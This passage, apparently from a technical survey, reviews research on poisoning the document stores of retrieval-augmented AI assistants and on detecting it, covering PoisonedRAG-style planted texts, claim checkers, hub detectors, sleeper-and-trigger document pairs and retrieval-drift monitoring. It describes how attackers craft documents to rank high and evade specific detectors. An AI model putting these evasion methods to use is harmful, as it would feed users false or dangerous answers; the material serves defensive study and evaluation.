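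Most detectors of added text target PoisonedRAG, a 2025 attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five added texts per question. According to *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), each text opens with a close match to the question, so that the search ranks it high, and then states the false answer as fact. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack with three language models and three sets of questions, and it succeeded 82–98% of the time. The system tested retrieved five passages per question, so the added texts could fill the whole prompt. Voting among passages helps little in that case, and RobustRAG, which relies on such a vote, still gave the attacker's answer 71–95% of the time.

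A repeated question is the easiest sign to look for. One of Bin Munir and colleagues' filters discards a retrieved document if its first 20 tokens overlap too much with the question. On Natural Questions, this filter alone cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%. When the attacker reworded the start of the added texts, the search still returned nearly all of them, but the filter removed almost none.

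Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested a similar rule that covers the whole document. It rejects documents that contain at least a set share of the question's words, with rarer words counting for more. With the threshold at 95%, it removed every added document that copied the full question. But an attacker can succeed with only part of the question. On scientific questions with at least eight significant words, documents containing four of those words, about 40% of the total, reached the top ten for 89.5% of the questions. A lower threshold would catch more of these documents, but legitimate pages also tend to contain the words of the questions they answer. Sung and colleagues warn that such rules can sharply reduce search quality when there is no attack.

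Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for added texts that resemble one another. Their program works on the stored corpus, before anyone asks a question:

1. It embeds every document and links each one to its nearest neighbours.
2. It removes all links except those with unusually high similarity. The cut-off is μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of similarity in a sample of links, and z sets how unusual a link must be.
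3. It flags every group of three or more documents in which each has a link to all the others.

Jin and colleagues tested the program on six datasets and against seven attacks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, removing the flagged documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6%. Removing some legitimate documents by mistake did little harm, because other documents contained the same information. A staff handbook has less such repetition, and the old copies left behind by a reorganisation could form the kind of group that the program flags as an attack.

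Attackers can also avoid forming a group. Jin and colleagues found that attackers who used fewer or less similar documents could largely evade the program, but with a lower success rate. The reduction may be small. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, added one document per question and reached success rates of 61–91%, although two of their three test collections held no more than 200 legitimate passages, so the added document competed with few others in the search. Wei and colleagues mixed texts from three attack methods, which made the texts less alike. TrustRAG, an earlier defence that groups similar passages after retrieval, had kept the success rate of each method alone below 4% on Natural Questions with the Llama-3.1-8B model, but the mixture succeeded 13% of the time.

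Other detectors have the opposite weakness and miss groups of planted passages. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested one that makes the system decline to answer when the search scores of the retrieved passages look abnormal. They set it to raise a false alarm on about 1% of honest searches. With one added passage among the five retrieved, it stopped 59 of 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim, but with five added passages it stopped none. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out against four honest ones, while five leave no honest passages for comparison. An operator could combine this detector with a search for groups, since each covers a case that the other misses.

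*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing edits. It used a language model to rewrite genuine passages by adding invented statements, reversing a key fact or corrupting a step of reasoning. An attack counted as successful only if the altered passage outranked the original, so the test resembles adding a false copy more than replacing a page. The filter generates an answer to each question from all five retrieved passages, then five more answers, each with a different passage left out. It discards the passage whose removal most changes the answer or most reduces the model's uncertainty.

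No attack succeeded with the filter on, but only 3–10% had succeeded without any defence. Kumar and colleagues excluded several kinds of attack, including hidden instructions, floods of irrelevant text and passages optimised against a particular search model. They also describe how the filter can fail. It misses a false claim that appears in two passages, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. A date that is wrong by one year may change the answer too little to trigger the filter. Like RAGSentinel, the filter can also discard a legitimate page that is the only source of a fact, in this case because removing the page changes the answer.

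People reading single documents also miss well-written attacks. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with research experience in language processing judged 600 documents. They flagged 57% of the PoisonedRAG texts but only 15% of the more fluent texts from a newer attack.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

Bin Munir and colleagues combine their word-overlap rule with two other filters. One embeds the 50 retrieved documents with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The other uses a language model to judge whether each document contradicts the model's prior knowledge. By default, the system calls the language model only when the other two filters disagree. In this setting, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO.

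The filters also discarded honest documents, which those figures don't count. In the test with reworded openings, clustering removed about 17 of the 50 documents for each question on Natural Questions. About half of the five malicious texts survived, so only about 2.5 of the 17 were malicious. The other 14.5 were honest, about a third of the honest documents retrieved. The system can still answer correctly if the remaining documents contain the same fact. But if people inspected the documents it flagged, about six out of seven would be false alarms. Bin Munir and colleagues say larger tests of false alarms are the most urgent work remaining.

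Even the number of successful attacks depends on how they are scored. Dahal and Xiong recorded the system's answer to every question with and without the attack, and in each case with and without the defence. They first counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the response. By that measure, TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA with one added passage, because it removed the false answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. When they read those 40 pairs of responses, they confirmed 16 of the improvements but only 6 of the failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the system mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When they used a judge model to count only responses that endorsed the false answer, TrustRAG cut the success rate from 35% to 11%.

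The same experiment included a simple defence, instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. This raised the success rate, as scored by the judge model, from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

### Checking a number against other sources

Because a changed number barely moves an embedding, Patil built RAGShield's claim checker to compare the numbers themselves. Suppose a document gives the standard deduction for a single filer as $15,500, while the correct figure is $15,000. The checker works as follows:

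1. **Find the number.** Text patterns pick out dollar amounts, percentages, monthly rates and dates.
2. **Find its subject.** Another 120 patterns recognise subjects such as "standard deduction", and 16 recognise qualifiers such as "single filer". If a sentence has a number but no subject, the program takes the subject from an earlier sentence or, failing that, from a later one. The result is a claim with four parts: standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars.
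3. **Look up the same claim elsewhere.** The program searches a registry of claims extracted from the corpus. Here, three other sources say $15,000. If it finds no exact match, it tries claims with the same subject and unit, then claims with values within 15%.
4. **Compare the values.** None of the three sources agrees with $15,500, so the program marks the claim as suspicious. It blocks the document and gives the model a passage with $15,000 instead.
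5. **Check the date.** A calendar lists when each agency normally changes its figures. The US tax authority, the IRS, announces new amounts in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. The program would flag a change made in March.

The label in step 4 depends on how many other sources there are and how many agree:

| Other sources with the claim | Share that agree | Label |
|---|---|---|
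| Two or more | Over 80% | Verified |
| Two or more | Some, but no more than 80% | Disputed |
| Two or more | None | Suspicious |
| One | It disagrees | Suspicious |
| One | It agrees | Unverified |
| None | – | Unverified |

Patil's example concerns a new document, but the comparison also works for an in-place edit if other pages contain the same figure. If four pages give the figure as $15,000 and an insider changes one of them, the other three will contradict it. If only one page has the figure, the comparison finds no evidence against the edit, because the program ignores earlier claims from the same source. Only the calendar check can then catch the edit, and an insider can avoid that check by waiting until November.

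As with RobustRAG's votes, outdated copies can block an honest update. If an editor corrects one of the four pages after a real increase, the published rule would mark the correct page as suspicious and substitute a passage with the old figure. This would happen even in November, because the comparison does not account for the calendar. Patil advises updating the registry when an agency publishes new values, but an operator would have to do this before anyone edits the pages.

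### Results on tax documents

Patil tested the checker on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications. It found 2,205 numerical claims in 674 of the passages and linked 99.8% of them to a subject, although this figure doesn't show how often the subject was correct. Patil created the attacks by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000 to real figures, or by lowering them by about 3% to imitate last year's amount. The checker caught all 430 altered claims. A baseline that compared embeddings caught 79, or 18.4%. It is unclear how the baseline caught even that many, since Patil also reports that none of 100 altered IRS passages had embeddings that moved far enough to cross the usual thresholds.

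The test included only claims that the checker could compare with another passage. Of the 199 distinct claims in the corpus, Patil used the 86 that appeared in at least two passages and altered each in five ways. The checker has the least evidence for the other 113. The five alterations also add little information, because a method that compares exact values will usually treat a change of $1 like a change of $1,000. If we count 86 independent cases instead of 430, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed attacks extends to about 4%, not the published 1%. In a separate test with three honest sources, the checker caught only 83% of the altered claims.

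The comparison with other defences is weaker still. Patil reimplemented RobustRAG, TrustRAG and RAGPart from their published descriptions and ran them on a different collection of 1,012 passages, where they missed 88 to 90 of 100 altered claims. Patil acknowledges that the original programs might perform differently. These defences were also built to resist added passages, not edits. Their poor results show that operators shouldn't rely on them to catch edits, but don't show that the claim checker is better at resisting added passages.

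Patil measured false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures. The checker flagged none of them, but it had nothing to compare. A more useful test would run it on the unaltered IRS publications. They contain worksheets and worked examples, where an amount can legitimately differ from the official figure. Without such a test, an operator can't tell how often the checker would flag unaltered passages.

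Patil also made 139 attempts to evade the checker, using seven methods, and reports that it detected 69.1% of them. The checker caught four of the methods every time and missed the other three every time: numbers written as words, abbreviations such as "$15.5K", and amounts given as a percentage of the previous year's figure. The detection rate therefore depends on how often Patil tried each method, and an attacker who knew the results would choose one of the three that the checker always missed.

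Patil argues that a language model is also less likely to repeat a figure in one of these forms, which would weaken the attack. That may be true of percentages, which require a calculation, but a current model should have no difficulty repeating "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars". A program that converts words and abbreviations into digits would close two of the three gaps. The handbook's "three days" would also need new patterns, because it is neither a dollar amount nor a percentage, and the figure would still have no second source.

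### Screening edits for contradictions

Many harmful edits change no numbers. To cover these, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their screen compared new text with the nearest existing sentences and treated a high probability of contradiction as a warning. They expected it to catch silent factual overrides, which are edits that replace a fact without indicating the change.

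They measured the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation: pick one tampered item and one honest item at random, and AUROC is the probability that the tampered one gets the higher suspicion score. Ties count as half:

AUROC = P(tampered > honest) + ½ · P(tampered = honest)

A perfect screen has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two tampered edits score 0.1 and 0.3, and two honest ones score 0.2 and 0.6. Of the four pairs of one tampered and one honest edit, the tampered edit scores higher in only one (0.3 against 0.2), so the AUROC is 0.25.

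The inference model's AUROC was 0.18, much worse than guessing, because it usually rated the tampered text as less suspicious than the honest text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attribute this to a known bias in such models, which tend to predict that one sentence implies another if the two share most of their words. "The standard deduction for a single filer is $15,000" and the same sentence with $15,500 differ in one word out of nine. An honest addition has more new words, so the model is less likely to treat it as a restatement. They tested one small model, and a larger one might rely less on shared words.

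They then tried the reverse, treating close resemblance to existing text as the warning sign. This near-duplicate signal reached an AUROC of 0.998, but the result came from an exploratory analysis after the original screen had failed, so it needs a fresh test. The signal also fails if the attacker rewrites the whole passage, because the new text no longer resembles the old.

At a score of 0.998, an average of 0.2% of honest items would look more suspicious than a given tampered one. In a month with 10,000 honest edits, a reviewer who started with the most suspicious would read about 20 honest ones before reaching the tampered one. This estimate assumes that honest edits look like the honest items in the test, but an honest update to the deduction is also a near-copy with one changed fact, just like a tampered version.

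Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested the contradiction screen on 19 cases as part of a complete update system. Rules about signatures, version order and who may change existing text stopped all 12 attacks on the update procedure. The system's two wrong decisions both came from the content screen, which quarantined a harmless addition and mishandled a malicious one that didn't overlap with existing text.

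Deletions and moves are also hard to catch. If someone deletes the exception for contractors, nothing in the remaining rule contradicts the old page. A screen could instead check whether the new page still implies everything on the old one, but that would flag every deletion. When the company splits its handbook, the new documents would pass even this stricter check if they were checked together, and the claim checker would find the same figures as before, so neither would catch the contractor's wrong answer.

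### Language models as reviewers of edits

A large language model could compare the old and new versions of a page and explain what changed. Patil rejected this approach without testing it, citing error rates of 10–30% on simple numerical comparisons. Current models should easily detect that $15,500 has replaced $15,000, especially if they are given a diff. Checking whether the new figure is right is harder, because the diff doesn't contain that information.

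Bin Munir and colleagues' language-model filter gives some indirect evidence. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answers the question from memory and then judges whether each retrieved document contradicts that answer. Against PoisonedRAG texts with reworded openings, adding this filter cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. On HotpotQA with the original attack, running it on every question raised the attack's success rate from 12% with the other two filters to 31% with all three. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this increase to the model discarding legitimate passages along with the malicious ones.

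They also asked ten questions about events that happened after the model's training. The model had no basis for judging the documents, so the filter kept them all. The model would be equally unable to judge a company's private rules from memory.

None of these experiments had a large language model review old and new versions of documents with a realistic mix of honest and malicious edits. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on why writers revise their texts, lists collections that could supply material for such a test, drawn from Wikipedia histories, successive drafts of scientific papers and student essays. Most of these edits were presumably honest, so researchers could use them to measure false alarms. They would have to add the hardest cases to judge, such as a genuine annual increase next to an invented one. They could then run the test with and without the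 official announcement to measure how much the model's accuracy depends on it.

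## Experiments on monitoring which documents are retrieved

A harmful document can affect an answer only if the search returns it, so an operator can monitor the search results as well as the text. The usual method is to save a list of questions, called a fixed query set, run it before and after each corpus change, and compare the retrieved chunks. This doesn't require anyone to judge whether a changed sentence is true, but it also can't show whether the new results are better or worse.

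### Four measures of a changed search

Let A be the top-k chunks for a question before a change and B the top-k chunks after it. The simplest measure is the share of places that both lists have in common:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Kendall's tau measures changes in rank. It takes every pair of chunks that appear in both lists and checks whether they are still in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

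It is 1 if the order hasn't changed and −1 if it has completely reversed. The other two measures are about particular documents:

share(d) = questions whose top-k includes document d / all questions

recent = places in the top-k held by recently changed documents / k

Take the question "How many days a week can I work from home?" before and after the company splits its staff handbook.

| Rank | Before | After |
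|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote work: the rule and the exception | Working arrangements: the rule |
| 2 | Benefits | Benefits |
| 3 | Welcome letter | Welcome letter |
| 4 | Equipment | Equipment |
| 5 | Expenses | Expenses |

Four of the five chunks are the same, so overlap is 80%. Those four form six pairs, all in the same order, so τ is 1. One of the five chunks now comes from a new document, so the recent share is 20%. The measured change is small for a reorganisation, but the results no longer include the exception for contractors.

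An operator could detect the loss by tracking how often each sentence is retrieved, instead of each chunk. Suppose the fixed query set has 100 questions, and the old remote-work chunk appeared for 12 of them. After the split, the rule still appears for 12, but the exception appears for only 2. A log of sentence hashes would show the exception's share falling from 12% to 2%, while a log of chunks would show only that two new entries had replaced an old one, as in any split. The experiments below count whole documents or chunks, so they don't test this idea.

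Identifying chunks by hash also prevents a false alarm. If the lists use file paths instead, renaming a folder can reduce their overlap to zero even though the search returned the same text.

### How much change to expect

To set an alarm, an operator needs to know how much a harmless update changes the retrieved results. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* reports a test that ran 100 questions on about 7,920 passages, then ran them again after adding about 1,980 more. With three types of index, the top-50 lists from before and after the addition overlapped by 79–81% on average, and τ was exactly 1.

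Both results are unsurprising. The new passages made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they were about as relevant as the old ones, about 20% of the retrieved passages would be new. An embedding search scores each chunk only against the question, so adding chunks can't reorder the others. But overlap varied between questions, from 64% to 92% with one index type.

If new documents make up 1% of a corpus but 10% of the retrieved results, an operator should find out why, although the cause may be an import on a popular subject. If unedited chunks change order relative to each other in a pure embedding search, something has altered their embeddings or the index. If the search also uses keyword scores, their order can change for ordinary reasons. Replacing the embedding model requires a new baseline, because any two of the three models in the same study shared only 43–54% of their top 50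 results.

A targeted attack can push the share of new documents in the search results far outside the expected range. Sung and colleagues added five documents for each query to SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. The five made up 0.1% of the collection but took half of the top ten results in a combined keyword and embedding search. A relevant abstract still appeared in the top ten for 55% of the queries, down from 66%. A monitor that checked only whether a correct document still appeared would have detected a change for about 12% of the queries. Counting recently added documents in the top ten would have flagged every query.

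That works only if the fixed query set includes the targeted question or one like it. If staff ask 20,000 different questions and the set holds 500 of them, an attack on one randomly chosen question has a 2.5% chance of targeting a question in the set. Similar questions in the set make detection more likely, but an insider who has seen the set can choose a question unlike any of them. Replacing some of the set's questions each month makes this harder.

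### Separating changes in the corpus from changes in the questions

Logs of live searches cover every question that people ask, but they mix two causes. A page's share of retrievals can rise because the corpus changed or because people started asking about something else. If M is the measure of interest, the operator can split the total change into two parts:

M(new corpus, new questions) − M(old corpus, old questions) =

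[M(new corpus, old questions) − M(old corpus, old questions)]

\+ [M(new corpus, new questions) − M(new corpus, old questions)]

The first bracketed term is the change due to the corpus, which the operator measures by running the same questions on both snapshots. The rest is due to the questions. Suppose the expenses page appears for 4% of questions in May and 10% in June. If it appears for 5% of May's questions when they are run on June's index, the corpus accounts for one percentage point of the rise and the questions account for five, perhaps because many employees went to a conference. The search settings and embedding model have to stay the same in both runs, or their effects will be counted as corpus changes.

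Keller, Breuer and Schaer faced this problem in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), which used data from the French search engine Qwant. Both the web pages and the users' queries changed between June and September 2022, so they kept only the 124 queries that occurred in all three snapshots. They also ran an unchanged BM25 keyword search on each snapshot for comparison.

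The score of a system that reranked results with monoT5 rose from 0.295 to 0.311 on nDCG, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant pages near the top. But BM25, the keyword search used as a reference, rose from 0.269 to 0.306, so monoT5's lead shrank from about 10% to 2%. Keeping the queries fixed did not completely isolate the effect of the corpus, because the relevance labels came from users' clicks, which also changed. A company could likewise use a keyword search as a reference for its embedding search. If the results of both shift after an update, the documents are the likely cause, but if only the embedding search shifts, it makes more sense to check the embeddings.

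An operator can also compare old and new questions without searching the corpus at all. *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a legal search competition, contains a worked example with 2,001 old queries and 400 new ones:

1. Embed all the queries.
2. For each old query, calculate the average cosine similarity to its five nearest neighbours among the other old queries.
3. Find the level that only 5% of the old queries fall below.
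4. Compare each new query with its five nearest old queries, and count how many fall below that level.

If nothing has changed, the figure should be about 5%. It was 2.75% with one embedding model and 6.25% with another, slightly below the expected value in one case and slightly above it in the other. A change of one or two percentage points is therefore weak grounds for an alarm. If the figure rose to 20%, staff would probably be asking about new subjects, and the fixed query set would need new questions.

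*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, therefore recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or referring the user to a person. This measure would be zero for the handbook question because the assistant answers confidently before and after the split. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends also scoring the answers for correctness.

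*RAGOps* (2025) recommends testing after changes to the pipeline, watching for gradual shifts in the data, and preparing new test questions before a new subject or language enters the corpus. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a sample of questions before a new index goes live. For a growing collection, *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) suggests weekly triggers for updating the index, including the rate of new documents and the gap between the index and the live collection. The data couldn't show whether updating at those times helps, because for all 100 training queries with dated relevant documents, the newest relevant one had appeared before March 2025. Updates from March to May therefore mostly added documents that didn't answer the queries.

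### Hubs and how Cisco's detector finds them

A hub is a document that a search returns for unusually many unrelated questions. Hubs can arise without an attacker, because a chunk near the centre of the embeddings is fairly close to everything. *HypRAG* (2026) measured hubs using 100,000 web passages and 6,980 questions. With one embedding design, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the top ten results for any question. The remaining 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 top-ten places, about 27 each. The normal level of concentration therefore depends on the embedding model, and an operator has to measure it.

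Attackers can make hubs that are much stronger than natural ones. In an experiment in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), researchers used only 100 text captions to alter an image, which was then the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions. The most common natural hub was the top result for 102 captions.

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe a free program from the network equipment company Cisco that scans an index for such documents:

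1. **Sample queries.** In the tests, half of the 10,000 queries were the embeddings of random documents, and half were the centres of clusters of documents. The program can also use real questions.
2. **Count weighted hits.** It retrieves the top 20 for each query. A document earns more for a high rank or a close match than for barely making the list.
3. **Find outliers.** It compares each document's hit rate h with the median, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. A common form of the score is z = (h − median) / (1.4826 · MAD).
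4. **Measure the spread.** It sorts the queries into n clusters by subject and finds the share p of a document's hits that comes from each. The spread is −Σ p · log p / log n, which is 1 if the hits come evenly from all clusters and 0 if they all come from one.
5. **Combine the scores.** It adds these results to those of other checks, such as whether the document keeps its hits when the queries change slightly, and ranks the documents by the total.

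The median matters because a hub distorts the mean. Suppose five documents have hit rates of 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 40%. The mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so the hub is only two standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3% and the MAD is one point, which gives the hub a score of about 25.

### What a 0.2% alert budget means

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections and counted how many were among the highest-scoring items. The alert budget is the share of items that people inspect.

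| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Items inspected | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photos of food) | 5,010 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| MS-COCO (photos with captions) | 5,008 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| MS-COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA (financial questions and answers) | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 |

The headline result, 90% recall at a 0.2% budget, comes from the two image collections. The only text collection in this table had five hubs. In each collection, the smallest budget happened to equal the number of hubs, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

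In a corpus of one million documents, 0.2% is 2,000 documents to inspect. If the corpus contained ten hubs and the scan found nine, the other 1,991 documents would be false alarms. At five minutes per document, inspecting all 2,000 would take about 167 hours.

Habler and colleagues propose a fixed threshold to avoid this. They scanned one million passages from MS MARCO without planting any hubs. The 2,000 highest-scoring passages all scored below 10, while planted hubs in the small collections had scored between 13 and 17. A threshold of 10 would therefore have flagged nothing in the large collection. But the test doesn't show that a hub planted there would score above 10.

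The scores may not be comparable across collections of such different sizes. If the scan used the same 10,000 queries, it produced 200,000 top-20 results, so at least 800,000 passages had no hits. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the score depends on how the program avoids dividing by zero.

Adding many hubs also weakens detection, because the hubs change what looks normal. The outlier score separated hubs from other items perfectly when hubs made up at most 2% of a collection. At 10%, its AUROC was 0.95 on FiQA and 0.76 on a collection of computer code. Habler's team argues that counting new documents would reveal an attack that large, which is reasonable for added documents, but a count would miss edits to existing ones.

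### Scanning one subject at a time

An attacker may want a hub for only one subject, such as medical advice. Habler's team tested this with ten malicious single-subject hubs and 15 harmless hubs that appeared for questions on every subject. When the list was limited to ten documents, a scan of the whole collection found none of the malicious hubs, because the harmless ones filled the list. When the researchers scanned only with queries on the target subject, they found all ten.

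An operator who doesn't know the target has to scan every subject. MS-COCO has 40 subject categories, so a budget of ten items for each could mean inspecting up to 400 of its 5,008 items.

*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) found no such advantage. Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's detector on 100,000 financial, medical and scientific documents, and it found all the hubs with or without subject-level scans. This independent evidence is useful because the detector research also underlies a commercial Cisco product, according to *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* (Chang, Habler and Narajala).

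The two results are compatible. In the Cisco test, the malicious hubs scored higher than nearly all ordinary items (the AUROC was 0.995), but 15 hubs with even higher scores had filled the budget. Pathak and Sharma's test had no such hubs. They also explain that in most embedding models, a document close to many questions on one subject tends to be close to questions on others, so it shows up in a general scan. The exception was a narrow, distinct subject with only 50 questions, where a hub could escape both kinds of scan.

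Their own method applies the same idea to each document before it enters the index. It counts how many saved questions would include the document in their top ten:

h(d) = saved questions whose top ten d would enter / all saved questions

Pathak and Sharma set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. With that threshold, in their main test setting, the method caught every effective hub they had built directly as an embedding. An attacker who can submit only text has to find words that produce such an embedding. The method caught 91% of hubs made this way on average over five runs, and a version that examined each subject separately caught 85%.

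The false alarms fell mostly on popular documents. The method flagged about 1% of overviews and definitions, but 86% of the legitimate documents that searches returned most often. The threshold was 0.07% of 5,571 questions, so a document could be flagged if searches returned it for only about four of them. A company's most useful pages would be the most likely to set off a false alarm, and someone would have to check where those pages came from.

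Hub detectors also don't cover attacks that target a single question. Pathak and Sharma exclude these attacks from their study, and Habler's team lists attacks with few hits as a limitation. A false document about remote work needs to be retrieved only when someone asks about remote work, just as an accurate one would be.

### Comparing sensitive and harmless questions

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, looks for documents retrieved mainly for sensitive questions. The study's attack pairs a "sleeper" document, which discusses legitimate procedures in words that link it to the attack's subject, with a "trigger" document, which contains harmful instructions, such as how to disable a login check. The attacker wants both to be retrieved for one sensitive question but seldom for harmless ones.

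Thornton's query pattern differential, or QPD, measures that difference:

QPD(d) = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals)

A document retrieved nine times for sensitive questions and once for harmless ones scores 0.9. A document retrieved only once, for a sensitive question, scores 1, so a company's genuine page on access to personnel files could look highly suspicious. A false remote-work rule would score close to zero because questions about remote work are harmless.

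Thornton compared QPD with three other detectors on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from a dataset called FEVER. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | FEVER | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
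| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Unusual words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the corpus's average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that often appear together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

Words like "bypass" stand out on Wikipedia but not on a security site, which explains why the word-based detector did so much worse there. QPD was the best of the four detectors on both corpora. With false alarms limited to 0.01% of documents, it caught 66.7% of malicious documents on FEVER but only 16.7% on Security Stack Exchange.

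The comparison of the two corpora used only nine attacks on each, so a few documents could change these percentages considerably. The FEVER result is also odd, because QPD did better on that corpus even though the pattern it is meant to detect was weaker there. All nine FEVER attacks failed to stay hidden, and the planted documents appeared for 50–70% of harmless questions. A document that appears for every sensitive question and 60% of harmless ones has a QPD of about 0.63, well short of the extreme score that is supposed to reveal an attack.

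Thornton also reports 6.8 and 9.7 alerts per day at that false-alarm rate. These figures are 0.01% of the number of documents in each corpus, so they describe one scan of the corpus per day rather than alerts observed in a running system. At the same rate, a corpus of one million documents would produce 100 false alarms per scan.

A case study on 156,777 documents from a network security company covers only three attack scenarios and doesn't test QPD. Attack documents written for other corpora never appeared in the results, but documents tailored to the company's embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. This shows that planted documents can rank high in a large technical corpus, but the study doesn't measure how often a monitor would catch them.

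Thornton also proposes an alarm for documents that searches rarely returned before but suddenly return often. The paper doesn't test this alarm, because a test would need a system that had been running for a long time. Legitimate documents, such as a page on tax forms in the week before a deadline, can also become popular suddenly. Running old questions on the new index would help distinguish such cases from a change to the corpus.

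The study mainly recommends adding BM25 keyword scores to the embedding search. With embeddings alone, both attack documents appeared in 38% of 50 attempts, and in 6% they also stayed hidden on harmless questions. Adding keyword scores reduced both figures to zero. When the attacker optimised for keywords too, both documents appeared in all 25 attempts, and in 20–44% they also stayed hidden, depending on the weight of the keyword scores. Thornton compares this 20–44% with the original 38%, but the equivalent figure is 6%, so the stronger attack did better against the combined search than the simpler one did against embeddings alone. The stronger attack was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where ranking high is easier, so the benefit of the combined search against a capable attacker is uncertain.

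When the documents reached the prompt, five older language models gave usable attack instructions in 47–93% of cases across 15 scenarios. None of the models did so when only the sleeper was present.

### When the answer changes but the search results don't

All of these tests can miss an in-place edit. If an insider changes the standard deduction on a page from $15,000 to $15,500, the page's embedding barely moves, so the page normally keeps its rank. The search then returns the wrong figure, while overlap stays at 100%, τ stays at 1, and the page's share of retrievals, hub score and QPD don't change.

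Only the share of results from recently changed documents changes, because it is calculated from the change log as well as the ranking. An honest correction changes it as much as an attack does, so it can't identify an attack. It does show which questions an edit could affect. An operator can rerun those questions and compare the answers, starting with the edits that affect the most people. For example, if the deduction page appeared for 8% of last month's questions, the operator would check an edit to it before an edit to a page that appeared twice.

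The method covers only questions whose results still include the edited chunk. To catch a chunk that has dropped out of the results, as the exception for contractors did, the operator also has to rerun every question whose results included the old version.

### When the search results change but the answers don't

Monitoring which documents are retrieved can also raise a false alarm after a routine update. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, enlarging a web collection from one part to seven left an average of only 1.19 of the original eight documents in the results, yet most answers kept their meaning. An overlap this low is about what we would expect from the collection's growth alone. If the seven parts are equally large and equally relevant, one-seventh of the eight results, or 1.14 documents, should still come from the original part.

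Overlap also did not predict well which answers would change. Questions with a stable change of answer kept fewer documents on average (0.83, compared with 1.23 for the others), but there was no steady trend and the statistical tests were inconclusive. An operator who read the questions with the lowest overlap first would have had little reason to expect to find the changed answers there.

Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, found a similar pattern after a real reorganisation. They compared ten software projects' files from October 2024 and October 2025, using 203 questions about LangChain. During that year, reorganisation and deletions cut LangChain's collection from 11,037 chunks to 3,628, and its share of the relevant chunks fell from 51% to 25%. An alarm based on each source's share would have gone off, but the ten projects' files still supported all but one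 of the 640 facts needed to answer the questions, as assessed with a judge model. Much of the support had moved to other projects, including LlamaIndex, a rival toolkit.

Kuissi and colleagues checked whether the supporting text existed but did not test whether an assistant would answer correctly. The text became harder to find with BM25, where the share of needed facts in the top 20 results fell from 58% to 49%, while one of the best embedding models stayed at 87%. Instructions for LlamaIndex may also be of little use to someone programming with LangChain. If an exception is missing from a company's handbook, no rival publisher will have kept it, so the same fall in a page's share could mean that the only copy is gone.

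## Experiments on tracing a wrong answer to a document

When monitoring misses a harmful change, the operator may first hear about it from a user who reports a wrong answer. The operator then has to trace the answer to chunks in the prompt, and those chunks to a change in the corpus. Researchers have built several programs for the first step, but nearly all of their tests use text planted by an attacker.

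### What to save with each answer

By the time someone reports a wrong answer, the corpus has probably changed again, so the system has to save the evidence when it answers. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a tracing program, RAGCharacter, that logs the ranked search results, the chunks in the prompt and their positions, the full prompt, and the answer. The table adds a few items that an investigation of corpus changes would also need.

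| Saved item | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Question, time and any follow-up searches | Asking again in the user's own words |
| Ranked chunks, well beyond the top-k | Seeing what nearly reached the prompt |
| Hash and version of each chunk | Recovering the wording and its provenance record |
| Snapshot and search settings | Repeating the search |
| Full prompt | Repeating the answer without the search |
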